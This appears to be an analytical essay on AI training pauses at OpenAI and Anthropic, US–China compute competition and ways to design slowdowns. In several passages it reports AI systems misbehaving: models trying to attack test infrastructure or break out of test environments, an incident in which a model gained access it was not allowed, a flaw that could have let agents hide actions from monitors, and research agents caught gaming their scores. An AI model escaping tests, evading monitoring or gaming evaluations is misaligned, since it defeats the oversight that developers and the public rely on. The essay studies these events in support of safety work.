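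OpenAI's two halts lasted 14 and 11 days, for a total of 25 days, about 60 percent of Anthropic's planned 42-day delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought the two companies had slowed by about the same amount, which would leave the gap between them nearly unchanged. But a day without RL may not set a company back by the same amount as a day without pretraining.

### Six weeks at twice the speed

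METR's November 2026 assessment has mixed implications for the size of the winter delay. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

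If METR's estimate is right, a complete six-week halt in late 2026 would have held back about as much progress as a three-month halt in 2024. This supports Amodei's view that six weeks is very substantial. His own reason is that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

But Anthropic delayed only pretraining. If the rest of its research continues at the doubled pace, more improvements will be ready for the January run. Suppose algorithms used to become six times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, and METR's doubling applies to them too. They would then become 6², or 36, times as efficient in a year. After six weeks, the gain would be

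36^(42/365) ≈ 1.51,

or 51 percent, compared with 23 percent at the old pace. With 17 percent more compute, the January run could be worth about 1.8 times the November one.

This is an upper estimate, because moving 100 technical staff to safety should slow capability research and some improvements can only be tested in a large run. It is still much smaller than the tenfold steps that worry AI Impacts. The overhang from this delay should be modest even if METR is right about the speed.

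Readers could also mistake the doubled pace for catch-up. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks and then resumed at twice its old pace, it would return to its 2024 and 2025 trend line six weeks after the restart. If the pace would have doubled anyway, Anthropic would still be six weeks behind where it would have been without the halt.

### Whether the halts changed the risk

The companies have provided more evidence of changes in their practices than of changes in risk. OpenAI monitors more of its training and keeps frontier models off the internet while they train. Anthropic checks its RL environments more carefully and has a detector that can end a test when a model tries to escape. These measures are specific enough that staff or outside evaluators could confirm whether the companies follow them.

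Some evidence also suggests that newer models behave better. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the systems around the test. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running lines of alignment work, including changes made before RL, so two weeks without RL can't account for most of it.

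Finding no failures in testing also doesn't rule out rare ones. If a model passes 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A large RL run can involve far more than 100 attempts. At a failure rate of 0.01 percent, a million attempts would produce about 100 failures.

The September incident is evidence that the summer's work left dangerous gaps. It happened less than a month after OpenAI restarted its large run under the new requirements. The safeguards may have made the incident less severe, since OpenAI says that the model gained only limited access and that the company contained the problem. Still, judging the summer halt by OpenAI's list of improvements would have been too optimistic.

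In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to Reuters, OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Anthropic has better evidence that the work it did in the spring could reduce risk. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, and in simulations it tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

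The experiment supports the idea that flawed environments can make a model dangerous, so a month spent finding and fixing them could make later models safer. It doesn't show how much safer, because it used a concentrated set of flawed environments, whereas such environments made up a little over a tenth of Anthropic's normal mix before the April freeze. Some remained after the freeze, partly because human reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about them. Anthropic suspects that these flaws contributed to its summer incidents.

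Critics have mostly accepted that the pauses were useful but objected to how the companies make and use them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the summer pauses a good first step. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), he said that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Gizmodo accused the labs of voicing insincere support for a coordinated slowdown while they kept training and deploying new models.

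Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will push other companies to match them, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this sometimes works, but thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate and that its presence at the frontier encourages others to race. If he is right, Anthropic could meet every goal it set for the six weeks and still begin training a model that it doesn't know how to make safe.

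January will be a limited test of Anthropic's commitment. If the company extends the delay because its security or alignment work is unfinished, that will show that its condition for restarting can hold up a model. If it starts on time, outsiders will need to know what the standard was and who checked it to judge whether Anthropic met it.

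## Rivals that keep training, and developers cut off from chips

Anthropic's winter delay applies only to Anthropic. Its rivals can keep training through December and January, and customers who want a stronger model can buy it from whichever lab has one. A pause at one lab can therefore delay the frontier less than it delays that lab.

### How much one lab can delay the frontier

Suppose a lab is two months ahead of its closest rival, and a halt leaves it three months behind schedule. The rival then reaches the next milestone first, two months later than the halted lab would have, so the frontier is delayed by two months. If the rival's schedule doesn't change, the delay at the frontier is the halted lab's remaining delay or its original lead, whichever is smaller. A year's halt would delay the frontier by only two weeks if the rival were two weeks behind.

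A short pause may leave the order of rivals unchanged, because it can set a lab back by much less than the length of the pause. Lifland reports that in his group's modeling, a six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The lab's other research continues, so a rival a month behind would stay behind. If Anthropic kept, throughout the takeoff, to its 14-day wait before using a new model in research, the median delay would be longer: about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

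A long halt could also shrink the lead. A halted lab keeps its products, so customers have little reason to leave at first. Once a rival sells something clearly better, they may switch, giving the rival more money for chips. Researchers who want to build frontier models may leave too.

Researchers who left an American lab would probably go to another one. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. America's advantage in attracting researchers may be fading, however. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a Stanford finding that the flow of technical experts to the United States is slowing to a trickle.

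### What followers get from the leader

Followers learn from the leader, so halting the leader slows them too, an effect the calculation above leaves out by treating the rival's schedule as fixed. Some of this learning is copying. Epoch AI describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs released their own within months.

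Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method loosely called distillation. When DeepSeek's engineers trained a smaller open model with 32 billion parameters on answers from their reasoning model R1, it scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3 percent. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent on a harder competition test, against R1's 79.8 percent. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can make a lab's compute go several times further, but not ten times.

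Distilling a model doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (small pieces of text) are enough to distill R1, and the Chinese lab MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

After a leading lab halts training, followers can keep learning from its existing models' answers because those models stay on sale. They run out of things to learn only as they approach the leader's level. A lab that keeps training but releases nothing new gives followers no more to copy than a halted lab does, while its own lead grows. *America First*, an essay on pacing American AI, makes a similar point about slowing public releases without slowing internal progress as much.

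tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes distillation, espionage, smuggled chips, purchased RL environments and the use of American models in research. Only some of it would fade during an American pause. A smuggled chip works equally well whether or not American labs are training.

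### Gan's leader and follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival country to the single-lab model. The follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways:

follower's speed = *a* + *δG*.

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is how far its capability trails the leader's, and *δ* is the share of that gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan calls this learning "diffusion". It is fast while the gap is wide and stops when the gap closes.

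If the leader halts and *a* stays constant, the follower draws level after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* = *δG*/*a*.

The ratio *u* compares what the follower learns from the leader with what it discovers itself. A follower six months behind needs six months to catch up when *u* is close to zero, but 12 months when *u* is 3.9. It takes longer in the second case because the follower has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer, so it has to close the rest of the gap through its own slow research.

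Gan infers the ratio from the AI Futures Project's guesses that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to overtake a halted United States. With a six-month lag, a simple version of the model implies that about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. The full model, in which AI speeds up research, gives 81 percent, with diffusion closing 10.6 percent of the gap each month. In the simple version, a four-month lag would imply 94 percent and an eight-month lag 58 percent. Because the 81 percent is inferred partly from the one-year guess rather than measured, it can't be used as evidence for that guess.

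The leader can stay ahead of the follower by using as little as 0.86 percent of its compute for capability research, but near that minimum it has almost no time to respond to a surprise.

Whether a pause lowers the world's risk depends heavily on what happens once the first country finishes the takeoff. In one case Gan considers, the leader can then end the danger from the follower's AI, for example with a defensive intervention. In the other, the follower's development stays dangerous until the follower finishes too.

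| Policy | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Leader obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

With the follower left out, the risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent, but it raises the total danger. It slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower, which has weaker safety research, nearly catches up. An early pause avoids most of that. But the pause helps far less in the last column, so its value depends on an ability to stop other countries' AI that nobody has demonstrated.

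### Why time runs out in a mutual pause

If both countries pause, the capability gap between them stays the same, but the leader has less and less time to respond to cheating because both keep adding chips. In Gan's equations, those chips double research speed every year, so a follower that started cheating two years into the pause would do its own research four times as fast as at the start.

| Follower starts cheating | Speed of its own research | Time to draw level |
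|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1 | 12 months |
| Month 6 | 1.4 | 10.25 months |
| Month 12 | 2 | 8.61 months |
| Month 18 | 2.8 | 7.10 months |
| Month 24 | 4 | 5.74 months |

The simple formula gives almost the same result. Quadrupling *a* cuts *u* from 3.9 to 0.98, and the time falls from 12 months to

12 × ln(1.98)/ln(4.92) ≈ 5.1 months.

Extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not its learning from the leader, so the time doesn't fall to a quarter. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret program would be good enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

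Gan then asks how long both countries would keep paying for inspections. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5. As the response time shrinks, keeping that chance at 32 percent takes more intensive monitoring, which by month 18.9 costs more than cooperation is worth. Cooperation could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if it cost twice as much. A verified commitment by both countries to the same safety research would extend cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

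These dates depend on numbers Gan chose for illustration (the values of survival and control, the monitoring cost and the leader's 12-month response window) and on the AI Futures Project's guess at the follower's lag. The finding that time runs out at all is more robust, because it assumes only that compute keeps growing and that a follower can use it. Freezing or destroying chips would give more time. A 32 percent chance of detection only leaves cheaters worse off on average, and a government that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three.

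A fixed gap may also be a bad deal for the country behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The follower in Gan's model accepts partly because it expects half of the control in a race. If it expected only 40 percent, the cooperation would end at month 2.9.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

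Most recent estimates of the American lead are close to the AI Futures Project's. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire puts the gap at six to eight months. He also cites a joint American and British government assessment that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about six months behind in hacking skills. StanislavKrym, commenting in a thread on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), compares scores on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro first exceeded six months earlier, on April 23.

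The Stanford report that calls the lead "nearly erased" doesn't necessarily contradict them, since a small difference in scores can still take months to close. Comparisons of public models may also understate the lead, because distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use, and American labs have stronger models that they haven't released. But theft of those unreleased models could suddenly erase the lead.

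The AI Futures Project thinks a lead of this size allows a temporary domestic slowdown, because the United States could speed up again if China were about to pass it. It also argues that American labs can't currently keep out foreign governments. If a country races to superhuman AI with weak security, others may steal it, so slowing down while improving security could even produce a larger lead.

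The one-year estimate seems optimistic to me. Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, and Chinese labs have far more than that. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. Gan has a formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader. For one that starts six months behind and does research at a fraction *κ* of the leader's speed, it gives

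*T* = 12 × log₂(1 + 0.293/*κ*).

The square-root law gives *κ* = 1/1.87 for a 3.5-fold compute gap, and at that value the follower catches up with a halted leader in 7.6 months. Anything the follower learned from the leader's existing models would shorten that. The formula assumes equally good researchers, so it may underestimate the lead, but the AI Futures Project's one-year figure still shouldn't be treated as a safe minimum.

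Even a full year might not be enough. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, and probably an international agreement.

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack considers this its real advantage and argues that its lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. An American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. He adds that failed training runs, forced pauses, a canceled release and other setbacks have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall.

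This is a good argument for slowing down but a weaker one for stopping. A leader that halts training gets passed even if it has nine times the compute, because unused chips don't advance capability. The chips only help it recover after it restarts.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes the strongest objection to the nine-to-one figure. It argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one lab to match American capabilities, and that China appears to have enough to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute, spread over many companies, and its largest lab has two. If China pooled its single unit in one program, the American lab's advantage would be two to one, and its research would be about 1.4 times as fast, not three times. Parrack considers the possibility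 that China pools its compute and the United States can't. Pooling would take chips away from companies that serve customers, so Beijing would probably do it only if it cared a great deal about being first.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models that are one to two years behind while putting AI into robots, drones and other applications faster. If that is right, China might not try to race ahead during an American pause, although it would presumably welcome the chance to close the gap.

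### The H20 interruption

American export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, so they offer some evidence of what developers do when compute is scarce. They also briefly interrupted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. The H20 has much less computing power than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast memory makes it useful for running models. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July, the government said it would grant licenses. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

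The United States had interrupted sales, but its decision to allow them again wasn't enough to return them to normal. In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns.

If a lab whose compute doubles every six months missed three months of chip deliveries but received later ones on schedule, its compute would be about 19 days behind schedule a year after deliveries resumed. Chinese companies had also ordered many H20s before the halt and had other chips. No public evidence clearly links the halt to a delay in a Chinese model. Alibaba released Qwen3 in late April and Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July, but both companies had done much of the work before sales stopped, so the releases are weak evidence of the halt's effect.

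### DeepSeek and the efficiency that scarcity produced

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 became famous for coming close to the best American models with much less compute. Many people concluded that the export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese labs to become efficient. Brookings attributes the labs' turn to efficiency to the controls, weaker domestic chips, and having far less capital than their American rivals. Only the first of these would have disappeared if Washington had allowed unlimited chip sales.

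Some of DeepSeek's engineering was clearly a response to its hardware. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. Its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and limited how many machines the model could send each piece of text to, which a lab with faster connections would have had less reason to do.

Other parts of DeepSeek-V3's design would probably have come anyway. V3 is a mixture of experts, a design Google had worked on for years. DeepSeek also found a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it answers, which saves money for any company with many users.

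A rough calculation shows how much remains to explain. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and its speculative guess for o1 is ten times that. R1 came out about four months after the first version of o1. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, four months of ordinary progress accounts for a factor of

6^(4/12) ≈ 1.8,

which leaves about 5.5. Scarcity may explain part of that, but so may copying, any distillation, differences between the models and a bad guess about o1. The comparison therefore gives an upper limit on what scarcity contributed, and a shaky one.

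A lab short of chips also gains little lasting advantage from new methods if it publishes them, because labs with more chips can use them too. Epoch AI points out that if a method helps both sides equally, a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold. It also notes that Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Scarcity pushes researchers toward methods that save compute, but it also limits the experiments they can run to find those methods.

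### Long restrictions

A restriction lasting years affects compute very differently from a three-month halt. If two labs start with equal compute, and one doubles its compute every six months while the restricted lab doubles its own every nine, the restricted lab has a quarter as much after three years. By Gan's square-root law, its research is then half as fast, and the gap keeps growing.

On that reasoning, CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, expected the gap between the two countries to widen as controls increasingly hindered China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year but that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute. So far, neither forecast seems right about models. In December 2025, the best American model in Epoch AI's data scored 152 and DeepSeek's newest scored about 145. A gap of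 about six months remained in October 2026.

But a steady gap doesn't show that Chinese labs can manage without American chips. According to McGuire, the White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand and on data taken from American labs. He concludes that China is becoming more dependent on American technology. Anthropic, which would benefit from tighter rules, argues that closing these routes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

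Long restrictions also give a country time to build replacement chips. Building them is slow, and using them can cause further delays, as DeepSeek reportedly found when trying to train on Huawei chips. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia's H200, which Washington has moved toward selling to China, has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. Huawei expects its future chips to improve more slowly than Nvidia's.

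CSIS expects the controls to matter more later, because it thinks a single frontier model could require millions of chips by 2030. Kaplan's claim that most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations makes that forecast less certain. If the largest runs stop growing, the controls would mainly limit how many experiments a Chinese lab could run and how many customers it could serve.

### When the leader changes

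An interruption changes who leads if the remaining delay is longer than the interrupted developer's lead. Among American labs that are only weeks or months apart, an interruption could change which lab leads while delaying the frontier by only a few weeks. A halt at one American lab changes little about the US lead over China, because the other American labs stay ahead. A government order that stopped all of them for eight months might end that lead.

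A new leader doesn't always stay in front, however. Take the follower from the earlier calculation, which has 1/3.5 of the leader's compute and learns nothing from it. It passes a halted leader after 7.6 months, but its research is slower, so the leader can pass it again after restarting. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, the leader needs 1.83 units of research to finish. The follower needs 2.12, because it starts six months behind, and gathers them only 1/1.87 times as fast. It finishes in month 27.8, when 2^(*t*/12) reaches 4.97. A leader that halts for the first *h* months finishes at the same time if

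2^(*h*/12) + 1.83 = 4.97

*h* = 12 × log₂ 3.14 ≈ 19.8 months.

So the leader could halt for more than a year and a half and still finish first, though it would be behind for part of that time. If the follower had equal compute, it would catch up after 4.4 months and stay ahead after any longer halt. A lost lead is therefore harder to recover between similar American labs than between the United States and China. Diffusion would help the follower in both cases, so these figures are upper limits on how long the leader could halt and still finish first.

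People disagree about whether a temporary lead matters. Gan's agreement game assumes that a lead is valuable in itself, because a country could use it before either side finishes the takeoff. An article in Lawfare argues instead that AI capabilities will spread quickly and that a country gains little from a temporary lead unless it uses the lead to disable its rival permanently.

How a halt affects the risk of a catastrophe depends mainly on how careful the new leader is. If only the first model of its kind is dangerous, and a cautious lab's version carries a 5 percent risk while its rival's carries 8 percent, a halt that lets the rival go first adds three percentage points to the risk. The halt is worthwhile only if the extra weeks make the rival's model at least that much safer.

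## What makes a delay leave a lasting gain in safety

A delay makes later models safer only if it produces something that still protects people after training resumes. That could be a better training method, a data center that is harder to break into, a test that developers keep running, or a law, though any of these can become less effective over time.

### How gains last and how they fade

A safety method takes little effort to keep using, and if its inventor publishes it, rivals can use it too. Its value depends on how many generations of models it works for. Suppose a pause produces a method that removes 20 percent of the danger from each of the next six models, all equally dangerous without it. The total reduction is 1.2 times the danger of one untreated model. If the method loses half its effect with each new model, the total is only 0.39 times that danger.

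A safety method can stop working because developers change how they build models or because later training undoes its effect. Developers might also drop it because it makes models slower or less useful.

A lab needs to have security in place before it trains a model, because nobody can take back stolen weights. A month of security work before training protects the new model from its first day, which is part of Anthropic's reason for its winter delay. The protection weakens as attackers get better tools and the lab makes exceptions for teams in a hurry, so the lab has to keep working on security after the delay ends.

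Monitoring uses compute continuously, in OpenAI's case about a fifth as much as the inference being monitored. A lab that is falling behind will be tempted to cut it, though outside evaluators might notice. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Without such penalties, an evaluator can report that a lab has cut its monitoring but can't make the lab restore it. In November, Amodei called for legislation requiring embedded evaluators, which would partly answer Karpf's objection.

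A law can bind companies that would never have paused voluntarily, but it can also expire, go unenforced or set limits that better algorithms soon make irrelevant. Carlsmith thinks algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than access to compute, so any compute that escapes a restriction can produce more capable AI over time.

An agreement that collapses could leave the world worse off than if there had been no agreement. The AI Futures Project's long-term plan would have the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, a collapse in 2033 would lead to one that is 25 times (5²) as fast, with a year of progress taking about two weeks.

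The same rule gives much smaller effects for the shorter interruptions considered here. If compute doubles every six months, it quadruples during a deal that collapses after a year, and the explosion that follows is about 2.6 times as fast. If the deal collapses after six weeks, the explosion would be about 12 percent faster.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Some of the best evidence that extra compute can produce safety comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the experiment, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The behaviors included deception, reward hacking, and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

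Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent read earlier research, chose a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The agents could see one another's results before trying again, but they weren't allowed to train on test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

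The score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improved from 60 to 80 percent had closed half of the gap to 100 percent. The experiment combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent had to improve on all of them to score above zero.

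The agents reduced all ten failures, and their top methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is some evidence that safety methods can stay useful after the model they were developed on is replaced. When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not generalize.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about five points better than it is.

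Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a frontier lab's problem, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score reached 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, where o3 is 22 points above GPT-4o, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent could align a model much stronger than itself.

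Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks, so they might fade once a lab resumed normal training. The experiment also covered only failures that already had good tests. Some dangerous behavior may appear only when a model works independently for days, and each attempt to study it would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

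A monitor also caught the agents cheating 39 times in 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### Judging which research to do

Much safety research has no score to improve, so somebody has to judge which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make such judgments. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to rate them. Their benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers clearly preferred one.

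The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the estimate for human researchers is 77 percent. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 might be no better than chance. Two other strong models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, getting 69 percent right. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models overweight how directly each one answers it.

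The human judgments weren't very stable either. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. After discussion, they agreed on 68 percent of confident judgments, and on 77 percent of confident judgments with a large difference in ratings. A reader on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. TASTE is therefore better evidence that models disagree with experts than that they would choose worse research.

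*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in research generally. It compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with what researchers later published in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks as the researchers but seldom the same concrete approaches. They reached only about 18 percent of the human level at matching ideas, although this comparison would count a good idea as a failure if nobody published it.

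Chen and colleagues also found, consistent with these results, that giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their performance. An agent that can test 150 methods in two days doesn't need very good judgment about which to try first. In a project that takes months and has no clear measure of success, a poor choice wastes much more of a pause.

### No measured rate of safety progress

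In Gan's model, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard, and neither experiment supports a figure like that. Chen and colleagues measured how much training improved test scores. To estimate a monthly reduction in hazard from their results, we would need to know how much a better score lowers the chance of a catastrophe and whether months of work would keep producing gains like those of the first two days. TASTE measures agreement with experts rather than a rate of progress.

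The two results suggest that extra compute would speed up the part of safety research that concerns failures with good tests. If that part is 40 percent of the work and agents make it ten times as fast, all the work takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, which makes safety research about 1.6 times as fast overall. Even if agents did their part instantly, the speed would rise only to about 1.7 times, because people would still have to do the rest. A lab that uses a pause to build good tests for more kinds of failure could therefore gain more than one that just runs more agents.

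### Ways to arrange a delay

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short full stop | Simple to order and check | Ends on schedule, whatever researchers have found |
| Slower steady pace | More time with each new model | Longer exposure to the most dangerous models |
| Compute moved to safety and customers | Safety work gets more resources | Auditors must tell safety research from capability research |
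| Conditional restart | Lasts until the problem is fixed | Somebody must judge disputed evidence |
| Gradual rise in permitted scale | Smaller steps, with tests at each one | Better algorithms weaken the limit |

The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that slowing development at dangerous capability levels gives researchers more time to study models there than pausing beforehand does. Suppose development would normally take six months to pass through those levels. A six-month pause beforehand would still leave researchers only six months to study models at those levels. Halving the pace there would cause the same total delay but give them twelve months. The essay therefore favors adjustable limits on research compute.

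Slower growth in compute could produce such a pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, and predicts that if compute grows half as fast, task length will also grow half as fast. It finds the expected relationship between compute and task length within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This evidence is weaker for the frontier models of 2026, because Kaplan credits much of their progress to algorithms.

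A slowdown can also target AI's contribution to research. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would add about two months to the time until AI research is fully automated, and 3.5 to 5 months to the time until AI can do nearly all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter rule, under which labs could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Such waits would also give outsiders time to find problems before a flawed model helps train the next one.

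A conditional restart needs a standard that a lab could fail. For example, the standard might require 95 percent confidence that a model tries to escape in fewer than one run in 10,000. Meeting it would take about 30,000 independent test runs with no escape attempts, and the result would be valid only if the model doesn't behave better when it recognizes a test. Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment, and prefers caps on research compute for now. He still wants the government to be able to block dangerous training, because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

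Raising the permitted scale in stages would allow such tests at each step. A lab that increases its training compute tenfold by repeated doubling has at least three chances to stop along the way. Carlsmith expects that approving each next step, which he calls "green-lighting," would be harder under an international agreement than a simple halt, because the countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets to judge whether the step is safe.

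### Moving compute away from capability research

Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies log every computing job, classify it as capability research or something else, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Work that helps both safety and capability would count as capability research. Companies would then limit the share of computing used for capability research. The figures in the table are illustrative and rounded.

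| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customers | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the freed compute goes to customers. The share for other research nearly triples, but even if all of that share went to safety, safety learning would be only about 31 percent faster under Gan's equation. Most of the benefit would come from the extra time.

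Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay is for a stricter cap of 15 percent from January 2027. Working out how far that cap sets back a lab's research compute gives a similar figure. If compute doubles every six months, cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent undoes

6 × log₂(64/15) ≈ 12.6 months of growth.

Early milestones slip by less than this. In Gan's progress law, the lower share reduces research speed to √(15/64), or about 0.484 of normal. A milestone due after 24 months needs 2^(24/12) − 1 = 3 units of research, so the capped lab reaches it when

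2^(*t*/12) − 1 = 3/0.484

*t* ≈ 34.2 months.

That is about ten months late. A milestone due after one year would be about seven months late, and the delay for more distant milestones approaches 12.6 months. A year is therefore a plausible estimate of the delay, though by this law it is a little high for an explosion that would otherwise come within two years.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a different model, in which software improvements become harder to find as progress continues. A slowed lab still has easier improvements left, which lets it recover some speed. According to the post, the model probably underestimates the effect of a tenfold cut in compute somewhat, because some advances may require a lab to train a new AI model from scratch.

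The estimate also depends on what share of its compute a lab now uses for capability research. If the true share is 40 percent instead of 64, the same cap sets research compute back by only 8.5 months. This is one reason for companies to publish verified figures before anyone sets a cap.

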